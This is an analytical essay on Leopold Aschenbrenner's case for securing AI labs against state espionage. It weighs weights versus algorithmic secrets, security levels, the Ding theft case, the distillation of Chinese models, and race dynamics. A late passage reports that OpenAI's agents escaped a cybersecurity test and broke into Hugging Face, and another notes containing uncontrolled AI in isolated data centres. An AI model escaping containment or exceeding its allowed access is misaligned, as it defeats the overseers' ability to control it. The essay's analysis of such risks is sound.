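# "Lock Down the Labs": Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for securing AI labs against state espionage

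## What the essay says must be protected, and against whom

"Lock Down the Labs: Security for AGI" is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. He then founded an investment fund named after the series, which managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost about $35 billion that same month.

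In the opening essays of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human, including AI research) by about 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. "Lock Down the Labs" is the second of the four essays on "challenges" that follow. The others cover the race to build giant computing centres, controlling superintelligent systems, and staying ahead of China. After these essays, he predicts that the US government will have some form of its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

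Aschenbrenner argues in the security chapter that the leading American AI companies could not stop a foreign state, above all China, from stealing what they make. He predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months of June 2024. He gives no source for several of his most striking remarks about life inside the companies, and the front matter lists "SF-gossip" among his material, along with public information, his own ideas and general knowledge of the field.

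### Two things to steal

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published by the American research institute RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of all the spending on data, methods and computing power. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, or for training them with less computing power. Aschenbrenner treats weights and algorithmic secrets differently on four points.

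| | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | One finished model, ready to run | A method that works in every later training run |
| How the thief gets it | By copying a file from a server | By hacking a document store, hiring an employee, or talking to one for an hour |
| When the theft begins to matter | Once models can do AI research themselves | At once |
| Whom the company must trust | The few people and machines with access to the file | Everyone who knows the method: dozens of people per breakthrough at best |

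People at quantitative trading firms told Aschenbrenner that they could reveal enough to a competitor in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thinks many AI methods could be explained just as easily. Since those firms do keep their secrets, he concludes that AI companies could too. The comparison is a little optimistic, because trading firms never had a habit of publishing, whereas AI researchers, as he notes, published nearly everything until about 2022.

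The number of people with access is the harder problem. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across all the companies have access to the most important secrets, though he thinks only dozens at a given company need the working details of a given breakthrough. Employees can use a model without seeing its weights, because a server can run it while its software keeps them all away from the file. But people have to know a method to apply it, so protecting it means vetting and watching them.

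Aschenbrenner argued that labs needed to protect their secrets years before their weights, because a stolen training recipe is useful in every later training run. A developer who gets hold of it in 2024 can still use it to train an AGI in 2027. In his view, a stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the essay appeared, would do little for China without the recipe behind it, and the theft of weights would really matter only once the model was an AGI. He also believed that the decisive methods were being developed at the time. Companies were running short of fresh text to train on (the "data wall"), and their researchers were trying to get past it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and synthetic data, which models generate themselves. Without these methods, he argued, China would be stuck at the wall.

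Aschenbrenner argues that work on protecting model weights must also start now, even though the weights become critical later, because it requires new hardware and differently designed computing centres, which take years to prepare. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research just before an "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. China could run copies of the stolen model and start an explosion of its own, even from far behind.

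### Attackers and security levels

Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with state actors, meaning intelligence services and groups working for them, which have far more money, time and legal power than criminals. *Situational Awareness* lists many past operations as a warning. Attackers have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, got inside a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He concedes that less advanced attackers carried out some of these operations, which if anything strengthens his case, since states are more capable.

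Aschenbrenner did not think China was yet trying its hardest. He guessed that its leaders had not grasped what AGI would mean, and expected that once they did, they would commit billions of dollars, thousands of staff and possibly special forces. The companies therefore had to stay ahead of a growing effort. He also listed Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups as threats. He included the AI itself because a system that its developers have failed to control can do less harm if it cannot get out of a sealed computing centre.

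Security levels measure how much protection is enough by the strongest attacker it should stop. The RAND report by Nevo and colleagues defines five levels for model weights. It distinguishes 38 ways of attacking and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs. Less than three weeks before the essay, Google DeepMind had published its own scale, with levels from 0 to 4 and rough equivalents to RAND's levels.

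| RAND level | Strongest attacker the protections should stop | Google DeepMind's 2024 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None given |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None given |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Level 1, partly level 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Partly level 2, level 3 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Level 4 |

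Aschenbrenner wrote that defending against well-resourced criminals or terrorists would take about level 1.5 on Google DeepMind's security scale. Countries like North Korea would require level 3, and having "even a shot" at stopping the most capable states would require level 4. These figures are consistent with the equivalents in the table. He added that Google DeepMind, perhaps the most secure of the AI companies, admits to being at level 0.

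Google DeepMind never places itself on the security scale in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, so Aschenbrenner is inferring when he reports that the company admits to being at level 0. Level 0 is labelled "Status quo" and consists of industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control and tests by friendly attackers. The company presents its table as measures that "may be applied" to model weights. "Status quo" could describe Google's own practice in May 2024 or the industry's normal practice. Aschenbrenner's reading is natural, and Google may well have been at level 0.

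The framework has changed since. Google DeepMind (2025) began to recommend a security level for each of its capability thresholds, the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the company gave its levels the same goals as RAND's, though without adopting RAND's concrete measures. It recommends:

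- level 2+ (RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states) for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation;
- level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress;
- level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

These commitments are weaker than they look. Level 4 on Google DeepMind's 2024 scale corresponded roughly to RAND's level 5, but level 4 now means RAND's level 4. So even for the model whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most, the company recommends security one level below what would protect against a state's top-priority operation, and it stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level. It can also go ahead with less if it judges its security adequate, for instance because competitors protect similar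 models no better. The company grants that well-resourced states might want models that help with cyberattacks, but still thinks stronger security for them is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

The RAND and Google DeepMind scales both apply to model weights. Neither organization offers a comparable scale for algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought were more urgent to protect.

### The argument

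Put in order, Aschenbrenner's case has five premises.

1. AGI is near, and it will be militarily decisive. Once AGI can automate AI research, a decade of progress could take a year or less, and the country that gets to superintelligence even months ahead could have an overwhelming advantage.
2. A determined state could take either the weights or the secrets.
3. Theft would erase the lead, that is, the time by which American AI developers are ahead of Chinese ones.
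4. The lead is also the margin for safety. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure of its systems. A country one or two months ahead could not.
5. Adequate security takes years to build.

Aschenbrenner concludes that AI companies must start now with security measures that well-run private firms already use. They must bring in the government later, because he thinks only a state can keep out another state that has made stealing from them its top priority.

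The fourth premise gives people who worry about losing control of AI a reason to want American secrets kept, even if they care little which country wins. It depends on an assumption that Aschenbrenner barely defends, that American developers would use their lead to work on safety and not simply to go faster.

The urgency depends on Aschenbrenner's timeline. In June 2024 he considered AGI in three or four years a real possibility, and if securing the labs against state espionage takes about as long, they have no time to spare. If AGI were fifteen years away, the labs could put off most of the work, and the methods they leaked in 2024 might be obsolete before anyone could use them to build AGI.

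### Is AGI near?

Aschenbrenner extends past trends in AI progress to argue that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power that goes into leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together they give a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and carry out long tasks. By his comparison, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

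In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the law and security site Lawfare in August 2024, Trent Kannegieter found four leaps of faith in Aschenbrenner's argument.

Kannegieter argued that the high-school comparison hides how uneven models are. GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter but could not reliably do a shop assistant's job. If the comparison is wrong, the projection based on it is wrong too. He also denied that language models can reason. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never rose above 10 percent once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the best model scored 43 percent against a human average of 84. He added that good public text might run out around 2028, and that much expert knowledge was never written down. His last objection was that models hallucinate,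 meaning they present false statements as fact. An AI researcher that invents even a few results and then builds on them is useless, he argued, yet he found the word "hallucination" only once in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages.

He said AGI needed new tools and more time, not that it was impossible. He pointed out that even with a ten-year delay, it would arrive well before surveyed AI researchers expected; they gave even odds of automating work like AI research by 2060. A ten-year delay would also change the policy, because there would be time for safety research and for building trust between governments, and less excuse for desperate measures such as nationalising the companies or shutting out foreign researchers.

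The objection about reasoning has not held up. The new tools Kannegieter asked for arrived within months of his article. Starting in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI and then its competitors used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Aschenbrenner had named this as one way past the data wall. As of late 2026, models prove new mathematical theorems and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

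His point about reliability has held up better, and it affects whether AI can take over AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved, and that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the research as a whole. This is one company's account of its own work, and other developers may be further along. Still, a model that needs people to keep the research going is not yet AGI in the sense Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

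AGI had not arrived by early December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 still has a year to run. He may be wrong, but Kannegieter's forecast of an extra decade now looks less likely than his, and a slip from 2027 to 2029 would make little difference to a security programme that takes years.

The claim that AGI will be militarily decisive is less well supported. Aschenbrenner argues for it in other essays of the series and assumes it in this one. It depends on an intelligence explosion fast enough to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and Google DeepMind's findings show no sign of that so far. If stolen models would help terrorists and hackers but would not decide a contest between great powers, there would still be a case for better security, but at something like Google DeepMind's level 2+ rather than the level of a military base.

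## Would theft erase the American lead?

Aschenbrenner measures a lead in methods by the computing power it saves. If better algorithms let an American company train a model with a tenth of the computing power, a rival without them needs ten times as much to keep up. He expects algorithms to improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a lead of *t* years would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 10^(0.5*t*).

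| Lead in methods | Orders of magnitude | Equivalent in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | about 3 times |
| 2 years | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 years | 1.5 | about 30 times |
| 4 years | 2 | 100 times |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares the effect of leaked methods with that of American export controls on advanced chips, which he guesses make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. By his estimate of the trend, leaking one year's worth of methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

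The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the length of the lead, which Aschenbrenner mostly assumes. He writes that American labs would by default be "years ahead" if they kept their secrets, and equates that lead with having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. When an interviewer pressed him, he put the lead at two years, which gives only the bottom of that range. He expects further gains from "unhobbling" and from whatever gets models past the data wall, but does not quantify them. He also assumes that Chinese researchers would not find the same methods themselves, and that the methods would save as much computing power on Chinese hardware as on American hardware.

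### Theft of an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research. If China stole one, both countries would enter an intelligence explosion at about the same time. He expects China to skip safety precautions to win, which would push the United States to skip them too. Even if the United States stayed slightly ahead, it would no longer have time to be careful.

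Aschenbrenner writes that any American lead "would vanish". This goes too far, because a thief who copies the model does not get the computing centres. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, and would have less computing power for their experiments. Aschenbrenner answers that China might build more computing capacity than the United States. He thinks it could power a 100-gigawatt computing centre much more easily, and might learn to mass-produce adequate chips. If he is wrong about the chips, export controls would protect some of the lead even after a theft.

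Aschenbrenner suggests that a country with a lead of a year or two could pause for six months of safety work, use the new systems to build defences against weapons they have made possible, or give officials time to think. If the lead were only a month or two, any such delay would let the rival overtake it.

AI has already begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, studied the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.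 The estimate is still a stronger sign of acceleration than what Google DeepMind reported from its own work.

Aschenbrenner predicts a decade of progress in a year, which is far more than a doubling of the pace. But if the pace has doubled, a six-month lead now amounts to as much progress as a one-year lead did before. A thief who stole the model would also get some of the speed-up.

### Tacit knowledge and parallel invention

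In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a podcast interview released with the essays, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that spies could steal what matters, because part of a lab's advantage is the intuition of a few outstanding researchers, which isn't in the code. He added that China would have to adapt stolen methods to different chips. He also asked why Chinese researchers couldn't work out the key idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and whether, if it depends on intuition, they would have to hire the person who has it.

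Aschenbrenner replied that stolen weights avoid the problem, because the thief gets the end product. He said methods have several layers. The basic approach is quick to explain, but many details have to be right before it works. Below these layers is the engineering of very large training runs, which is harder to write down, and he expected China to manage that on its own. Patel asked why China could work out the engineering but not the new reinforcement learning. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner answered, and turned to the history of the German bomb project.

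Patel also argued that rivals often invent the same thing at about the same time, as several people did with the light bulb, because the state of a technology suggests the next step. Copying can even hold a thief back. He retold a story from the historian Richard Rhodes in which Soviet scientists thought they could improve on the American bomb, but the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria ordered them to copy it.

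Aschenbrenner answered that the United States has much better scientists and would be two years ahead if it locked down the labs. He added that even a lead of six months or a year would matter because AI would improve so fast during an intelligence explosion. But the shorter lead weakens the argument based on computing power, since six months of progress in methods is equivalent to increasing computing power by a factor of less than two, not ten. If secrecy provides only that much advantage, the case for it depends almost entirely on the intelligence explosion.

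His historical example is also weaker than he suggests. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured graphite and concluded that it would not work. Aschenbrenner writes that without Fermi's result to correct the error, the Germans chose heavy water, a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" their effort.

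Historians of the German project give the error less weight. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), writes that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities could explain results like Bothe's. The army's weapons office decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, and heavy water was available from occupied Norway. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to decide the war, and Germany never attempted anything on the scale of the American project. Fermi's silence may have helped, but publishing his result would probably not have given Germany a bomb.

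### From o1 to R1

Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China between June 2025 and June 2026. The best test case is the method he singled out, using reinforcement learning to get past the data wall.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The training method was the sort of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind.

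In January 2025, only four months after o1-preview and less than eight months after the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a description of how it was trained. China therefore had the method sooner than Aschenbrenner predicted. But his forecast was about leaks, and there is little evidence that DeepSeek got the method from an American lab.

DeepSeek had been working on the problem before o1 existed. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper it published in February 2024, described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's release of o1 also gave capable competitors information they could build on. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning and showed that the approach worked.

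American agencies accuse DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of American models. The list of models in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) does not settle whether it did. The list includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out after the original R1 and so could have helped only with later versions. Some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed to the original. According to the news site The Slop, DeepSeek has said that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on material from the web and did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI's models. It may still have used such data unintentionally, since the web is full of chatbot output.

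Espionage remains possible, because successful spying leaves little public evidence. But DeepSeek's earlier work makes independent discovery, which Patel predicted, at least as plausible. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead also looks optimistic, because the most important new method of the period remained an American advantage for about four months before a Chinese company published its own version.

### The gap in 2026

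Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

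In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on that result. But the British and American institutes found K3 significantly below the most recent leading models in cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, a record low. That percentage is hard to convert into months of lead, and the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state.

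By early December the gap looked wider. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰) cited the latest ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. It had ranked fourth until late October, when Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more questions that it keeps private, so part of the drop comes from the new test. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it measures long, difficult work, and suspects that American companies are pulling away because AI now helps to improve AI.

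A lead of seven or eight months falls between Aschenbrenner's two cases. It is much better than one or two months, but the six-month pause he wants to leave room for would use up nearly all of it. The measurements also cannot show how much longer the lead would be without theft. Chinese developers might be seven months behind because they steal constantly, or because a good competitor takes that long to catch up.

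### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no break-in or spy. Aschenbrenner does not discuss distillation in the chapter, and guarding weights and methods does not prevent it while a company sells access to its models. Only his most extreme measure, cutting the computers that run a model off from any outside network, would prevent it.

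On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They called the practice "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly pooled accounts and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They allegedly also used prompts that got a model to narrate its hidden reasoning, which helps a student model learn the method as well as the answer. According to SecureWorld, MiniMax, another of the six, redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

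In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Caixin Global, 2026).

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse the government of running the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes somewhat further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

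How much the companies gained is less clear. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July. That left time to improve a model late in training, but hardly enough to build one from scratch. According to an American diplomatic cable described in a Reuters report carried by GMA Network, distilled models seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but do not match its full performance. Kimi fell in the ranking when the tests became harder and less public, which fits that description but does not prove that distillation was the cause.

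A ban would be difficult to write, because developers and researchers also use distillation legitimately. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the example of Google, which distils its larger models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models (Toner, 2026). In July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction.

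Distillation weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that locking down the labs would preserve a long lead, since it lets competitors follow closely without stealing model weights or research methods. But it does not produce his worst case, because a developer who learns mainly from another company's models has trouble overtaking that company and cannot distil a model it keeps for its own use. If Anthropic or OpenAI built an automated researcher and gave no outsider access, a rival would have to steal the weights or the methods, or build one itself.

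The source of Chinese progress also affects how much safety a lead provides. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, people and data from the progress that depends on the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If most of it depends on the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, and a seven-month lead might allow a pause of more than seven months. If most of it is home-grown, China would still catch up in about seven months. Nobody has measured the shares well enough to know which is true, but stopping distillation would make a pause safer in either case.

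### The objection to a national race

In July 2024, some critics who share Aschenbrenner's fear of losing control of AI objected that his argument makes the danger worse, because by describing a race with China he was helping to start one. They argued that governments that believe their survival depends on winning will fund military projects, work in secret and stop trusting each other, making a joint slowdown almost impossible.

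The objection draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers have dealt with threats to all of humanity. Sears found that the powers tended to fail when each put its own national security first. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed because the Soviet Union would not give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The powers did better with the ozone hole, which none of them treated as a contest.

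The critics also doubt that a government would spend its lead on safety. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German effort had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who think they are in a race may keep racing even when they are well ahead. Worse, if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believes, a country that thought it was losing would have a reason to attack before its rival built one.

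Aschenbrenner replies in his later essay on China that a secure lead makes a deal possible. He thinks an agreement between equals would not last, because either side could break it and win within months. If China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for following safety rules. In the interview with Patel, he described a similar bargain, in which a small group of democracies builds AGI and offers some of the benefits to a wider group of countries, including dictatorships.

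Aschenbrenner is right that a country gives up bargaining power if its rival can steal whatever it builds. The critics partly agree, since they don't object to better cybersecurity or limits on the spread of weights as ordinary policy. But the Baruch Plan counts against his reply. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, a more secure lead than any AI company has now, and the Soviet Union still chose to catch up. It tested its own bomb three years later, with the help of stolen American designs. China is only about seven months behind in AI, so it has less reason to accept second place than the Soviet Union had.

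## How exposed the labs are, and what a lockdown would take

Aschenbrenner's second premise is that a determined state could steal either the weights or the secrets. A jury has confirmed one theft of AI secrets from a leading American developer, and there is good evidence that others were possible, but much of the remaining evidence is hearsay.

### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Around the same time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a jury in San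 Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August, less than seven months after the verdict, the judge overturned the espionage convictions for insufficient evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Espionage requires a thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. The jury had seen Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China catch up in computing power. The judge upheld the theft convictions, but he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

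Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

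If the theft really was feeble, it supports Aschenbrenner's argument. He thinks Google may have the best security of any AI company, and a disorganised thief copied its files for about a year without being stopped. But the files described chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They didn't contain model weights or the kind of training method that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. So far, the case proves that an employee could steal from Google, but not that a state did.

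### Weaknesses at OpenAI

The best evidence about model weights comes from William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. By this account, OpenAI had not restricted its weights to a handful of people, though a company can in principle do so. Saunders did not say that anyone stole the models. He is a single witness who had resigned because he no longer trusted the company's decisions, but he was describing access he had himself.

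Two years later, in July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They say they reached the company's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, reports that they worked under OpenAI's bug bounty program, that the company paid them $6,500, and that it says it has fixed the problems.

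This was a real weakness, though there is no evidence that the researchers could have reached the weights. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, pointed out that anyone can rent such tools for $200 a month. This matters because the security levels are based on the assumption that only well-funded attackers can do certain things. If AI gives a team of three some of the abilities of a much larger group, a company has to improve its defences just to stay at the same level.

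In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint doesn't say what he wanted the recordings for. He is a Saudi citizen, but neither the complaint nor OpenAI has named a foreign government or any other sponsor, and he has not been tried. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That list doesn't include conversations, which a hidden recorder would capture, and Aschenbrenner thought an hour of talk could give away a training method. But OpenAI found the device itself, and says it did so within days of its being planted.

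A lab's own AI can also be a security threat. Сизов notes that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centres partly to contain systems like these.

### Hearsay and official warnings

Aschenbrenner's most vivid claims are the hardest to check. He writes that a spy needs only to attend a party in San Francisco or look through office windows, but he doesn't name a company, date or secret. He may have seen such lapses himself at OpenAI. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all the labs' research and code every night, but offered no evidence.

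Situational Awareness also repeats a story from Aschenbrenner's friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone on Google's Gemini paper offering senior jobs. If that is true, it shows a problem that security can't fully solve, because companies can legally hire their rivals' employees, who bring what they know with them.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the report, interviewed people from AI companies, intelligence agencies and special forces, and concluded that all the big American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. They had heard of one successful attack on a leading technology company's AI data centre, in which the intruders stole intellectual property. That would be the kind of case Aschenbrenner warned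 about, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the report names neither the company nor the attacker.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These officials may know of cases that remain secret. But their criticism is awkward for Aschenbrenner because it targets the government he wants to put in charge of protecting the labs.

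Anthropic has given firmer evidence that people are trying to get into the labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that applicants using false identities had targeted it. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement is more reliable than gossip. But it describes only attempts, and the applicants may have wanted a salary rather than secrets.

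All this shows that people with far fewer resources than a state have got further than they should have, though none of it shows a foreign state taking the weights or training methods of a leading American model.

### Two tiers of protection

Aschenbrenner proposes a lockdown in two stages. Companies could carry out the first on their own by copying secretive trading firms or the way Google protects its customers' data, but he thinks the second needs the government.

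| | First tier: careful private firms | Second tier: with the government |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Background checks, access only to what a job requires, close monitoring of the dozens who know a breakthrough | Security clearances, regular integrity tests, reduced freedom to leave, prison for leaks |
| Workplaces and data centres | Secrets kept off easily hacked online services | Research in rooms built for classified work; data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases |
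| Hardware and software | Ordinary good practice | Checks on the whole hardware supply chain, encryption built into chips, several people's approval to run any code |
| Testing | Not specified | Constant trial attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body |

Aschenbrenner wants the second tier to cover the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them. During an intelligence explosion, companies would use both kinds of computer to run automated researchers, and a spy could steal the weights from either. But a company cannot sell a model to the public from a data centre with no outside connection, so full isolation would suit only models that a developer keeps for its own use.

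The claim that private effort would fail rests on the estimate of one unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner does not say how the expert reached this estimate.

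The RAND report on model weights supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Nevo and colleagues wrote that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights would take much more investment over several years, and they expected companies to need help from national security agencies. They did not estimate the probability of failure or conclude that the government should run the work.

AI labs could get government help with security without becoming a government project. Aschenbrenner says AI secrets deserve the same protection as the plans for the B-21 bomber. Northrop Grumman, a private company, builds that bomber under government security rules, and AI companies could work the same way, with cleared staff and NSA testers. His example therefore supports strict security better than it supports nationalisation.

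Aschenbrenner admits that the government's security record is mixed, and the theft of its security-clearance files is one example of its failures. But a private company cannot give its staff access to classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from it, or threaten them with the penalties for leaking state secrets.

### What a lockdown costs

Some people object that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States is better off with 90 percent of the speed as a national edge than with no edge because China has stolen everything. This comparison assumes that theft is certain without a lockdown and impossible with one.

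A fairer comparison needs two probabilities, which he does not supply. Let *p* be the chance of theft without a lockdown and *q* the chance with one, and suppose that theft destroys the whole edge. If the lockdown costs 10 percent of the edge, it is worth having when

0.9(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 0.1 + 0.9*q*.

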